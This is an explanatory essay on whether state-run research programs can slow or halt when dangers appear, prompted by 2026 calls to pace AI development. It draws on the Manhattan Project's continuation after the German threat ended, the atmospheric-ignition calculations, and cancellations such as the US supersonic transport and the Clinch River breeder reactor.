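# Can centrally mobilized national research programs slow down or pause when risks appear?

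## What does it mean for a national research program to pause?

Governments run some research as a national mission, in which the state sets the aim, pays for the work and puts it under one chain of command, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Much other research is done by companies and laboratories that compete with one another. Can a national mission slow down or stop when danger appears, and does it do so more readily than competing companies? The question became a political issue in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. Many of the people who run AI development now think a slowdown may be needed soon, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum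 grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. If competing companies cannot stop by themselves, putting the work under state control looks like a solution, provided that states are able to stop their own programs.

### Programs, markets and mixtures

In a centrally mobilized program, a state funds research, directs it through one chain of command and ranks it as a national priority. In market-driven research, many firms or laboratories choose their own projects and compete for money, customers or credit. In either setting, a warning sign is evidence, available during the work, that the work may cause serious harm or has lost its purpose.

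A state can command research, pay for it or merely regulate it, and few real cases involve only one of these. An Army general headed the Manhattan Project, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium works. Under Operation Warp Speed in 2020, the US government set the goal and paid rival drug companies to develop and manufacture covid vaccines, while the companies did most of the science. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the program as a model of mission-driven governance. The American state has mostly regulated nuclear power. Utilities decide whether to build a reactor, but safety oversight has raised the cost of building one tenfold, according to Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023).

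How a government can stop research depends on how far it commands, funds or regulates the work. If it commands the research, it can order a stop. If it only funds the research, it can withdraw the money, but the researchers may find another sponsor. If it regulates the research, it can refuse a permit, though that normally binds only people inside the country.

### Slowing, pausing, redirecting, cancelling

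People use "pause" loosely for several things. In a slowdown, the work continues at a deliberately lower speed. The 2026 proposals for "pacing" AI are an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause stops the work for a time and leaves open the possibility of restarting it. A moratorium is a pause by several parties together, whether by agreement or by order.

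Redirection moves people and money to a safer or different aim. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to develop machines that think, and shifted the funding to applied computing such as modelling nuclear explosions. Cancellation ends the program and releases its resources, as when a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Both cases come from *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas. The two categories can overlap, since DARPA's redirection was arguably a cancellation for the people who wanted thinking machines.

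*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for slowing down early rather than stopping late. It models a firm that scales up a technology whose dangers nobody yet knows. The firm learns both by building more and by waiting, and the level of the technology can never fall. The firm bears less of the harm than society does, or takes more of the gain, and the regulator knows neither its exact preferences nor everything it has learned. The paper proves that a speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit is a ceiling on the technology's level at each date, with no charge for staying below it, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. Among the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later.

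In this model, a pause means holding the ceiling at today's level. The level never falls in the model, so a halt after years of fast growth leaves in place everything built in those years, while going slowly now keeps open the option of halting at a lower level. Going slowly also delays technology that turns out to be harmless, and a full pause forgoes whatever could be learned only by building further. The proof assumes a single firm and a ceiling that always binds, whereas real governments have foreign rivals and subordinates who are slow to carry out orders.

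The choice between slowing and stopping may matter less in practice than it seems. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that slowing or steering the technology takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. If that is right, a government that cannot stop the work cannot reliably slow it either. Barnett makes an exception for governments willing to accept much less certainty, which could rely on legal liability or companies' self-reporting.

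### From a warning to a halt

A warning turns into a lasting halt only if five things happen.

1. Someone notices the warning. This takes an observer who understands the work, and it takes evidence that exists before the harm does. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however much the developers have built and tested.
2. The warning reaches a person with the authority to stop the work. In a national program few people have that authority, and rank and secrecy can stand between them and the engineer who saw the problem. In a private laboratory the engineer may work down the corridor from the chief executive, but the chief executive can stop only that one laboratory.
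3. That person has a reason to act. Regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when they approve something good, as Korzekwa points out, so they have a standing reason to refuse. The director of a crash program answers for delivery, and the incentive runs the other way.
4. People carry out the order. Whoever enforces it has to find the work and recognise it. An unauthorised nuclear plant gives itself away fairly early in construction, whereas a data centre that is training an AI may be hard to tell from one that is updating a search engine.
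5. The halt holds. Work can start again once attention fades, or move to another laboratory or another country.

How long a halt lasts depends partly on what knowledge is lost by stopping. Maas's *Technically Lost* describes two examples. NASA kept the design documents for the F-1 engine, which powered the Saturn V moon rocket, but in 2013 engineers still had to rework almost the whole design, because the original builders had made each engine by hand and left many of its quirks unrecorded. The makers of FOGBANK, a classified material in nuclear warheads, lost the method of producing it during the late 1980s, and their successors had to work it out again in the early 2000s. Maas estimates that in some cases such know-how has been lost in barely more than a decade. A long halt in a hardware program may therefore become harder to reverse as the people who could restart it retire.

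An AI model is a file, and it keeps its capabilities for as long as a copy exists. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, and a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Researchers can also move to states that resist monitoring. State programs add another difficulty, because a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of classified research too. Even a state with no secret program would then struggle to convince others that it has none.

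If any of the five steps fails, the work continues. As an illustration, if each step independently had an 80% chance of success, a warning would lead to a lasting halt about a third of the time. A single chain of command should help most with carrying out the order. It should help much less with finding a reason to act, because the person with the authority to end a national program is often the person who launched it.

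### What to ask of each case

Comparing a bomb project with a vaccine trial requires the same facts about both:

- how much time passed between the warning and the halt;
- who ordered the halt;
- what reason they gave, and what the likely reason was;
- whether the work later resumed or moved elsewhere.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) is a precedent for this. It is a set of case studies on environmental, workplace and consumer hazards. The agency asked contributors to date the early warnings and analyse whether and how people had used the information.

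The time to a pause runs from when people in or near the program could have known of the danger, which may be years before it became widely known. The reasons for a pause need the most care, because a government may cite cost when it stopped out of fear, or safety when it ran out of money. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas traces some halts to political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic haggling, and only a few to real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure. Maas also warns of the opposite mistake, where later observers decide that an abandoned technology could never have worked, although the state gave it up because of the danger.

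### The cases that nobody remembers

The well-known cases are not a random sample of research programs, because people remember new weapons and collapsed arms-control talks better than weapons that nobody built. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, describes a tendency to draw cautionary lessons from one failure, the Baruch Plan, which was the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Collections of case studies are selective too. The environment agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), uses its case studies to show the damage done by neglecting precaution, so its readers will come away thinking that warnings go unheeded, while readers of a list of abandoned technologies will think the opposite. Neither kind of collection shows how often a warning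 leads to a halt, because that requires a count of all the programs that received a warning.

Programs that stop early are also hard to study because they leave few records: a proposal, some minutes, perhaps a budget line, and even less if the work was secret. Early halts in response to a warning would be the most useful cases to observe, but they are the least likely to leave a trace. Evidence is scarce even for recent commercial technology. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, identifies two key empirical studies of non-development and calls for more research on what happens before deployment.

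Maas has made the broadest attempt to fill the gap. The collection had about 160 candidate cases when Maas described it in online comments, but many still needed checking. It covers restraint that actors chose alone, coordinated with others or had imposed on them by outsiders. Some entries look weak. For example, Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries would also explain it. The entry on nuclear weapons is the most useful because it includes a total. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 programs they undertook or considered, although the total depends on what counts as a program. Maas also lists features that seem to have helped actors give up a technology on their own, including strong ownership by a single institution. That is a point in favour of central control,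 though it rests on Maas's reading of unevenly documented cases.

AI Impacts, the research group where Korzekwa worked on the question, set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Stopping because of cost or lack of interest does not count. As of October 2023, the project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also had eleven plausible cases that had not been investigated and, under a separate heading, three technologies that people passed up for other reasons. One of those three is Excalibur, an American missile-defence project that Maas includes among those the United States gave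 up out of concern over risks and treaty commitments. Two careful collections thus classify the same halt differently, which suggests how uncertain the "likely reason" can be.

The group found its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, so the list shows that restraint happens but not how often. Korzekwa's biggest concern is that it is hard to say who was tempted. For example, vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. None of the three investigated cases is a single state program under one command, which limits what we can learn from them about national missions.

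Drug research partly avoids the selection problem, because sponsors enter clinical trials in public registries, where trials that stop remain listed. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that 7.9% of studies stop early and attributes only 12.7% of those stops to problems with efficacy or safety, or about one study in a hundred overall. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that, among 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals, 48% recruited too few patients, 4% found evidence of harm, and one in ten gave no reason. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that commercial or strategic decisions were the most common reason among 312 discontinued trials in mainland China, and that 90 of those trials later restarted.

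Drug trials are far smaller than national programs, and many have an independent committee whose job is to recommend stopping when patients are at risk. If danger accounts for so few of the stops even in drug trials, it would be surprising if it explained most cancellations of state programs. An account of a government halting a program because of danger needs to be checked against the more ordinary explanations, lack of money and loss of purpose, before it counts as evidence that states heed warnings.

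## Why did the Manhattan Project continue after the German threat had gone?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944, the Allies had found that Germany had no prospect of building one soon. The project continued, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. People usually conclude that the project had too much momentum to stop. Another interpretation is that the government had long intended to use the bomb against Japan, so the news about Germany gave it no reason to stop.

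### From the German race to Hiroshima

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that it might lead to a bomb. The warning had little effect at first. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to building a bomb and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

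General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. That December its leaders decided to build three large plants at once, each using a different method, because they expected at least one method to fail. By May 1943 the estimate for the whole project was roughly $850 million. The Military Policy Committee, which oversaw Groves, agreed not to pass this figure to higher authority yet, according to its *Minutes of Meetings*. Its members thought the numbers too uncertain and expected that a review in about August might cut some of the plants. Groves (1945) reported in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum for Secretary of War Henry Stimson, that the project had spent $1,493 million by 31 March 1945. About 92,000 people then worked at its three main sites.

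Evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb came in slowly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one, but they made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they heard. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team investigating German progress, found a large collection of German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), estimates that Groves was sure of this by early December and adds that he tried to limit the spread of the news to keep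 the scientists working.

On 23 April 1945 Groves told Stimson that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of developing one. Germany surrendered on 8 May. On 16 July the project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. In *The Test*, Groves (1945) called the result of this Trinity test "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations". A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, eight months after Groves had become sure there was no German bomb.

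### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Unlike his colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after learning that Germany was not building one. Rotblat, a Pole in the British team, wrote in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (excerpted by the museum as *Rotblat Account*) that Groves had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was shocked, but stayed. In October James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, as Rotblat (1989) recalled in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

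The reason colleagues most often gave Rotblat for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and would take up the question of control when peace came. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), the physicist Richard Feynman later said ruefully that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

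The plan to test first and debate afterwards left little time for debate, since only three weeks separated Trinity from Hiroshima. Using the Hiroshima bomb also did not depend on the test. That bomb had a simpler design than the Trinity device, and Groves had told Stimson in April that he expected to use it without a full-scale trial.

Rotblat's account needs some caution. He published it four decades after the events and warned that it left out personal matters that might be important. He remembered arriving at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book places Rotblat in Washington on 25 February. Wellerstein also reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that the British partly pushed Rotblat out, because they were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and it suited Chadwick to remove anyone who was not British. Groves's dinner remark is still plausible,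 because Groves (1963) said in a television interview that he had seen the need to keep the secrets from Russia almost from the start.

If Rotblat is right about the conditions of his release, his departure could not have prompted anyone to follow. Security officers had compiled a dossier that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. He refuted it, but their chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true but was not the reason he had given Chadwick.

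### How far the objections travelled

Other critics stayed in the project and tried to reach the president. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to bring the Soviet Union into an arrangement to control atomic energy before an arms race began. Roosevelt listened sympathetically and sent Bohr to Winston Churchill, who angrily refused. In September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea.

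Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, predicting that other countries would one day be able to smuggle atomic bombs into American cities. Einstein wrote a letter asking the president to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

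In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote the best-known of the objections. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. They answered the argument that the public would want a return on its money by pointing out that Americans had large stocks of poison gas and did not want to use them on Japan.

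The Franck Report reached Stimson's office within days. Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded it on 12 June with a covering note that, in Byers's reading, was meant to weaken its effect. Compton was also one of four scientists on the panel advising Stimson's committee on the bomb. On 16 June the panel replied that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but it also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it (Science Panel, 1945). Military censors later inked out parts of the report, including a whole sentence after the passage on the fear of Germany.

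In July, Szilard tried once more with a petition to President Truman that about 70 project scientists signed. The signers asked Truman to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before he used the bomb, and to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. Szilard sent the petition through the project's channels, but Groves held it until 1 August, and it did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. Szilard may not have expected it to change the decision, since he thought it important in itself for many scientists to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds.

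In these documents, the critics never asked the government to stop building bombs. Franck and colleagues even argued that if international control was impossible, the United States should keep the bomb hidden until it had finished the next stage of production, to lengthen its lead. The critics wanted to influence how the world would learn of the weapon. Their failure is good evidence that the leadership would not change its plans for using the bomb, but weak evidence about how it would have answered a request to halt the program.

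The country's leaders also knew about the danger of an arms race. On 25 April, when Truman had been president for less than two weeks, Stimson (1945) warned him that controlling the weapon would be extremely difficult and would require inspection rights that nobody had ever contemplated. Truman was the one person who could act on the warning, and he continued the project.

### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

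The project's scientists took one catastrophic risk seriously enough to calculate it. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything previously seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the worry to Compton. Ord quotes Compton's recollection that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In 1959 Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million.

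New calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread. The fullest surviving version is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The reaction can spread through the air only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away, so the three compared these two rates over a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of a value, they chose the most dangerous one. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell below three at the most extreme temperatures, but heating enough air that far would have required more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material to burn completely. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental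 basis.

LA-602 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so no one could have relied on it to approve the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished. LA-602 also gives no probability, so Compton's figure of three in a million comes from his own memory years later.

No outsider checked the reasoning because, as Ord points out, secrecy ruled out external review. He adds that the scientists wanted their country to have the weapon, which left them open to motivated thinking. He suggests that the project could at least have asked one separate team to work through the problem and another to argue against proceeding. Ord also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test as a reason to doubt that the experts' confidence was enough. Scientists from the same laboratory had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute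 nothing, and it exploded with three times the predicted force. That error does not make ignition of the air any more physically plausible, but it shows that the best people available could get a calculation badly wrong.

It is unclear whether a president approved the Trinity test. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) searched the records for an approval and raised the possibility that the test went ahead without any presidential action.

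The project's leaders handled the warning that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere better than they handled warnings about an arms race. Teller's concern quickly reached Compton through Oppenheimer, and Compton, if he remembered correctly, knew what result would have made him stop the work. It helped that physicists could settle the question by calculation. By contrast, nobody seems to have decided in advance what news about Germany would justify ending the project.

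### Momentum or intention?

The best evidence that the project had a purpose beyond Germany predates the intelligence of late 1944. When the Military Policy Committee discussed a first target in May 1943, most members favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note agreeing that they might, "after mature consideration", use the bomb against the Japanese. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan".

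"Always" goes too far, because fear of a German program shaped even the choice of Japan. The committee chose Japan in 1943 partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports that, by Groves's later account, Roosevelt said on 30 December 1944 that he was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary. Groves had become sure weeks earlier that Germany had no bomb. This evidence suggests that the government wanted a weapon to end the war, against whichever enemy was still fighting when it was ready. Beating Germany to the bomb was an urgent reason for speed, but it was never the only reason for building one.

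The argument that momentum kept the project going rests largely on Groves's own words. On 27 March 1945 he recorded a conversation with Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, who had asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves answered that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorised the work or merely permitted it. The two agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. In his memoir, excerpted by the blog Isegoria in *American strategy was based upon the assumption…* (2025), Groves wrote that the government became "increasingly committed" to using the bomb as it spent more money and effort. He described Truman's decision as one of "noninterference" with existing plans.

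The spending is weaker evidence of escalating commitment than it seems. Groves expected total spending to reach $1,950 million by the end of June 1945, so in late March the first bombs would still take roughly another half a billion dollars. An official who disregarded everything already spent could still have thought that a fair price for shortening the war with Japan. The remark about reputations is harder to explain this way because it concerns blame for past decisions, which is the kind of motive that theories of escalation emphasize. Historians have also found no sign that senior officials ever seriously debated whether to use the bomb, as opposed to where, when and how. Officials may have drifted into using it, but they would also have had little reason to debate its use if they thought their purpose was unchanged.

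On balance, the project continued up to August 1945 more because its leaders intended to use the bomb against Japan than because of momentum. The war with Japan was still causing heavy losses, and they had named Japan as a target well before the German threat disappeared. Whether the project could have been stopped remains untested, because nobody with the authority to stop it tried.

The plans for peacetime are harder to reconcile with the view that the project served a definite purpose. Groves's April memorandum called for continuous and vigorous research after the war, including work to improve the bomb, so that the United States would keep its lead. Japan's defeat would therefore not have ended the work either. Each time one reason for the project no longer applied, the government had another, and some of the scientists had heard only about the first.

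### A secret program with one sponsor

Few people were in a position to ask whether the reasons for the project still held. Groves listed seven members of Congress who knew its general purpose, and they knew only so that they could help pass its budget without public discussion. The project itself picked the scientists and industrialists who reviewed key phases of the work. Progress reports were carried to Roosevelt by hand and then returned to Groves, who kept the only copies, so a sceptic elsewhere in the government could not have read them.

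It is not clear that competing laboratories would have been better at stopping, but they might have made it harder to hide that the race with Germany was over. At Los Alamos, the man responsible for delivering the bomb could also influence who learned that the original reason for building it was gone. This problem comes more from secrecy than from state funding, but any Manhattan Project for AI would probably have both.

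The same concentration of authority made it easy for superiors to overrule Groves. He pressed repeatedly to bomb Kyoto because it was large enough to show the full extent of the damage, but Stimson kept it off the target list because of its history and religious importance. Under the standing order of 25 July, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. In a memorandum of 10 August, published as *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, Groves reported that the next would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, replied the same day that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority, and Truman told his cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop. The order took effect at once, but it covered only the bombing, and the plants went on making material for more bombs.

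## When have governments cancelled large programs, and was danger the reason?

Nobody with the authority to stop the Manhattan Project tried to. Governments have cancelled other large programs, but seldom because of danger. Of the eight cancellations in the table, four happened mainly because the program cost too much or was no longer useful, two because of politics or a change of leader, and two mainly because of danger. Both danger cases are arguable, since each program had also proved less useful than its sponsors hoped. The table lists well-known cases chosen to cover different kinds of ending, so these counts don't show how often governments stop dangerous work.

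| Program | Years | Money spent | Who ended it | Chief reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | 1943–1969 | No settled figure | President Nixon | Danger, with doubtful military value |
| US nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1.04 billion | President Kennedy | Cost and little military use |
| Project Plowshare (US civil nuclear explosions) | 1957–1977 | About $770 million | The government, by ending its funding | Danger, with poor economics |
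| Soviet N1 moon rocket | Early 1960s–1974 | Billions of roubles | A new chief designer | Change of leader, after four failed launches |
| US supersonic airliner | 1963–1971 | Nearly $1 billion | Congress | Cost, with environmental opposition |
| Clinch River breeder reactor (US) | 1970–1983 | Over $1 billion | Congress | Cost |
| Soviet river diversion | 1970s–1986 | No settled figure | The leadership under Gorbachev | Change of leader, with cost and environmental harm |
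| Superconducting Super Collider (US) | 1987–1993 | About $2 billion | Congress | Cost |
| *For comparison:* Concorde (Britain and France) | 1962–2003 | Over £1 billion to develop | Its airlines, by retiring it | Governments never cancelled it |

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American attempt to build a nuclear-powered military plane lasted 15 years and never produced a prototype. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission ran it together, and they kept switching between long-term research and a hurried effort to build a weapon. According to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a post-mortem by Congress's auditors, the Commission once waited more than two years for a decision from the Defense Department.

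The government reviewed the program often, but it sent temporary panels on brief visits, and few people served on more than one panel. A Defense Department group complained in 1957 that the program lacked firm direction, and a congressional committee found in 1959 that it still had no firm objectives. Officials ended the work about four years after the 1957 complaint, which was a clear warning that the program had lost its purpose.

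Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered aircraft program within ten weeks of taking office. Eisenhower's last budget had proposed halving the effort by dropping one of the two engines, without choosing which. In a message to Congress in March 1961, Kennedy wrote that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. He proposed to cut programs in which "a very dim promise no longer justifies a very large cost". Research on reactors and heat-resistant materials continued under the Atomic Energy Commission, partly with the same scientific teams.

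A crash of a nuclear-powered plane could have scattered radioactive material, and Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog lists concern about risk, alongside cost, as a reason the program ended. But neither Kennedy nor General Electric, which worked on one of the engines, attributed the cancellation to danger. Kennedy's stated reasons were only usefulness and cost. General Electric disputed his pessimism about the technology and attributed the cancellation to the lack of a military requirement for such a plane.

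### How Congress stopped the supersonic airliner

Kennedy also started a program that Congress later ended. In June 1963 he committed the government to helping industry build a supersonic transport, or SST, to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to develop the previous November. He acknowledged that European competition had spurred him on, and *Going Nowhere Fast*, in Invention & Technology, quotes him as saying in private, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle."

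Boeing's first design for a supersonic airliner, with wings that swung back in flight, proved too heavy and complex. Airlines still ordered 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, recounts how the program continued under three presidents despite technical setbacks and critical government reviews. It attributes the program's end to widespread public opposition. People had come to think that the government was wasting their taxes on an uneconomic plane that would also be a serious nuisance.

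Opponents of the supersonic transport objected to sonic booms, noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. President Nixon responded by separating the prototypes from the fleet. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, he pledged to hold back production until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". He was promising to pause later, so Congress had to trust that a government would still be willing to stop after it had built the prototypes.

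In May 1970 the House of Representatives narrowly approved the year's funding. In December the Senate cut all of it. The two houses then compromised by funding the work until March 1971 and holding a separate vote on whether to continue. That arrangement helped the opponents, because the money would run out unless both houses agreed to provide more.

The Nixon administration asked for $290 million for the supersonic transport (SST), according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. The House refused on 18 March 1971, though a week later the same newspaper's *Senate Defeats SST* gave the House vote as 215 to 204. Nixon telephoned wavering senators before their vote, according to the wire report *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. On 24 March, the Senate rejected an amendment to restore the money, with 46 votes for and 51 against (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*, 1971).

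Time's *How the SST Died* counted 17 Republican senators who voted against their own president, more than a third of the party's members in the Senate. It also noted that the 11 new senators split by the same margin as the 11 they had replaced. The 1970 election therefore did not decide the result in the Senate, because enough senators had already turned against the plane.

The administration tried once more in May to fund the plane. The Senate struck out $85.3 million for further development by 58 votes to 37, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1971). It then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported. Most of the plane's supporters therefore voted for compensation too. According to HistoryLink, 7,500 layoffs followed.

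Whether Congress stopped the SST over cost or harm is a closer call than the table suggests. The economic case had been weak for years, and unfavourable reviews alone had not stopped the work. The environmental movement did much to change the public mood around 1970, and without its campaign the program would probably have lasted longer. But the environmental objections might have failed against a plane that was likely to make money. The SST belongs under cost because its opponents could argue that it was a bad investment whether or not it harmed the atmosphere.

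### Concorde flew on

Britain and France faced much the same economics with Concorde and kept going. Their 1962 treaty had no clause allowing either country to withdraw. When a new British government wanted to cancel the program in 1964, it feared that France would sue for heavy damages, and it stayed in. Most of the foreign airlines that had taken options later dropped them. Concorde entered service in 1976 with only the two national airlines, which flew 14 aircraft between them until 2003. The two governments never recovered their development costs.

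Congress had to vote on funding for the American supersonic transport (SST) every year, while Britain and France each needed the other's consent to leave Concorde. That difference helps explain why Concorde survived and the SST did not, though by 1971 French support for Concorde was also stronger than congressional support for the SST. The United States dropped out of a technology race while its rivals carried on, including the Soviet Union, which was flying its own supersonic airliner. It lost little by doing so because hardly anyone wanted to buy the rival planes. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would find it much harder to drop out.

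### Clinch River and the technology pork barrel

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll and their colleagues, is the best-known study of why the American government stops such programs late. It examines six programs that were supposed to have commercial uses: the SST, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is the American term for public spending that politicians direct to their own districts to win votes.

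Cohen summarised the results in an interview with the writer Anne Michaud, published as *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. When the economists compared costs with benefits, they found only the satellites worthwhile, although Cohen also considered the solar cells a technical success. Cohen called the other four programs failures because the government did not rearrange them after getting disappointing results. She did not fault them for making no money, since research is a way of finding out whether something will work.

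Clinch River was the clearest example. It was a plan to build a demonstration breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in Tennessee. The plan assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing fast, that uranium was scarce and that the ordinary nuclear industry would keep booming. Cohen said all three assumptions had failed by 1975. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As its cost grew, officials paid for it by cutting back other breeder research, including the small-scale work that Cohen thought they should have been doing instead.

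President Carter tried to cancel Clinch River in 1977, largely because he feared that breeder reactors would spread plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Congress kept paying for it. This is the only case of the eight in which a head of government openly tried to end a civilian program over a danger and failed. Under a single chain of command, Carter could have stopped the reactor, but Nixon could also have kept the SST.

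Jobs were the main reason programs survived. Contractors for Clinch River had spread the work around the country, so the project had supporters in Congress from many states besides Tennessee. According to an essay in The American Prospect, the book also found that local spending did not sway members' votes when the benefit to their district was small, and that the pressure to continue was greatest once projects were running, because cancellation would then eliminate existing jobs rather than possible ones. Costs and benefits weigh most in the first debate, over whether to begin, when people know least about how the work will turn out.

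Programs without that kind of support could disappear quickly, whatever their merit. When the price of oil fell, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and its funding collapsed. Researchers learned from such reversals, and Cohen said they could win stability by making a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right".

Requiring private partners to share the cost did not ensure that bad projects were cancelled, though in theory they should end when companies refuse to put in more money. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, point out that the SST and Clinch River both began with apparently strict cost-sharing rules. When a large project got into trouble, the government paid a larger share. They add that an industry-wide project is less likely to be cancelled for succeeding, because no competing firm loses from its success. But if it fails, the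 government may never get the information it needs to stop the project in time.

Cohen and Noll think large projects become too politically important to abandon, whereas the American Prospect essay argues that very large projects are less prone to pork-barrel politics, because publicity makes party and ideology count for more than local jobs. The cases fit both claims at different stages. Size protected Clinch River and the SST for years, but each eventually became the subject of a national debate, and then local jobs were not enough to save it. The essay proposes settling the rules for continuing or stopping before any money is spent. Congress had done something similar with military bases by letting a commission draw up a list of closures that Congress could reject only as a whole.

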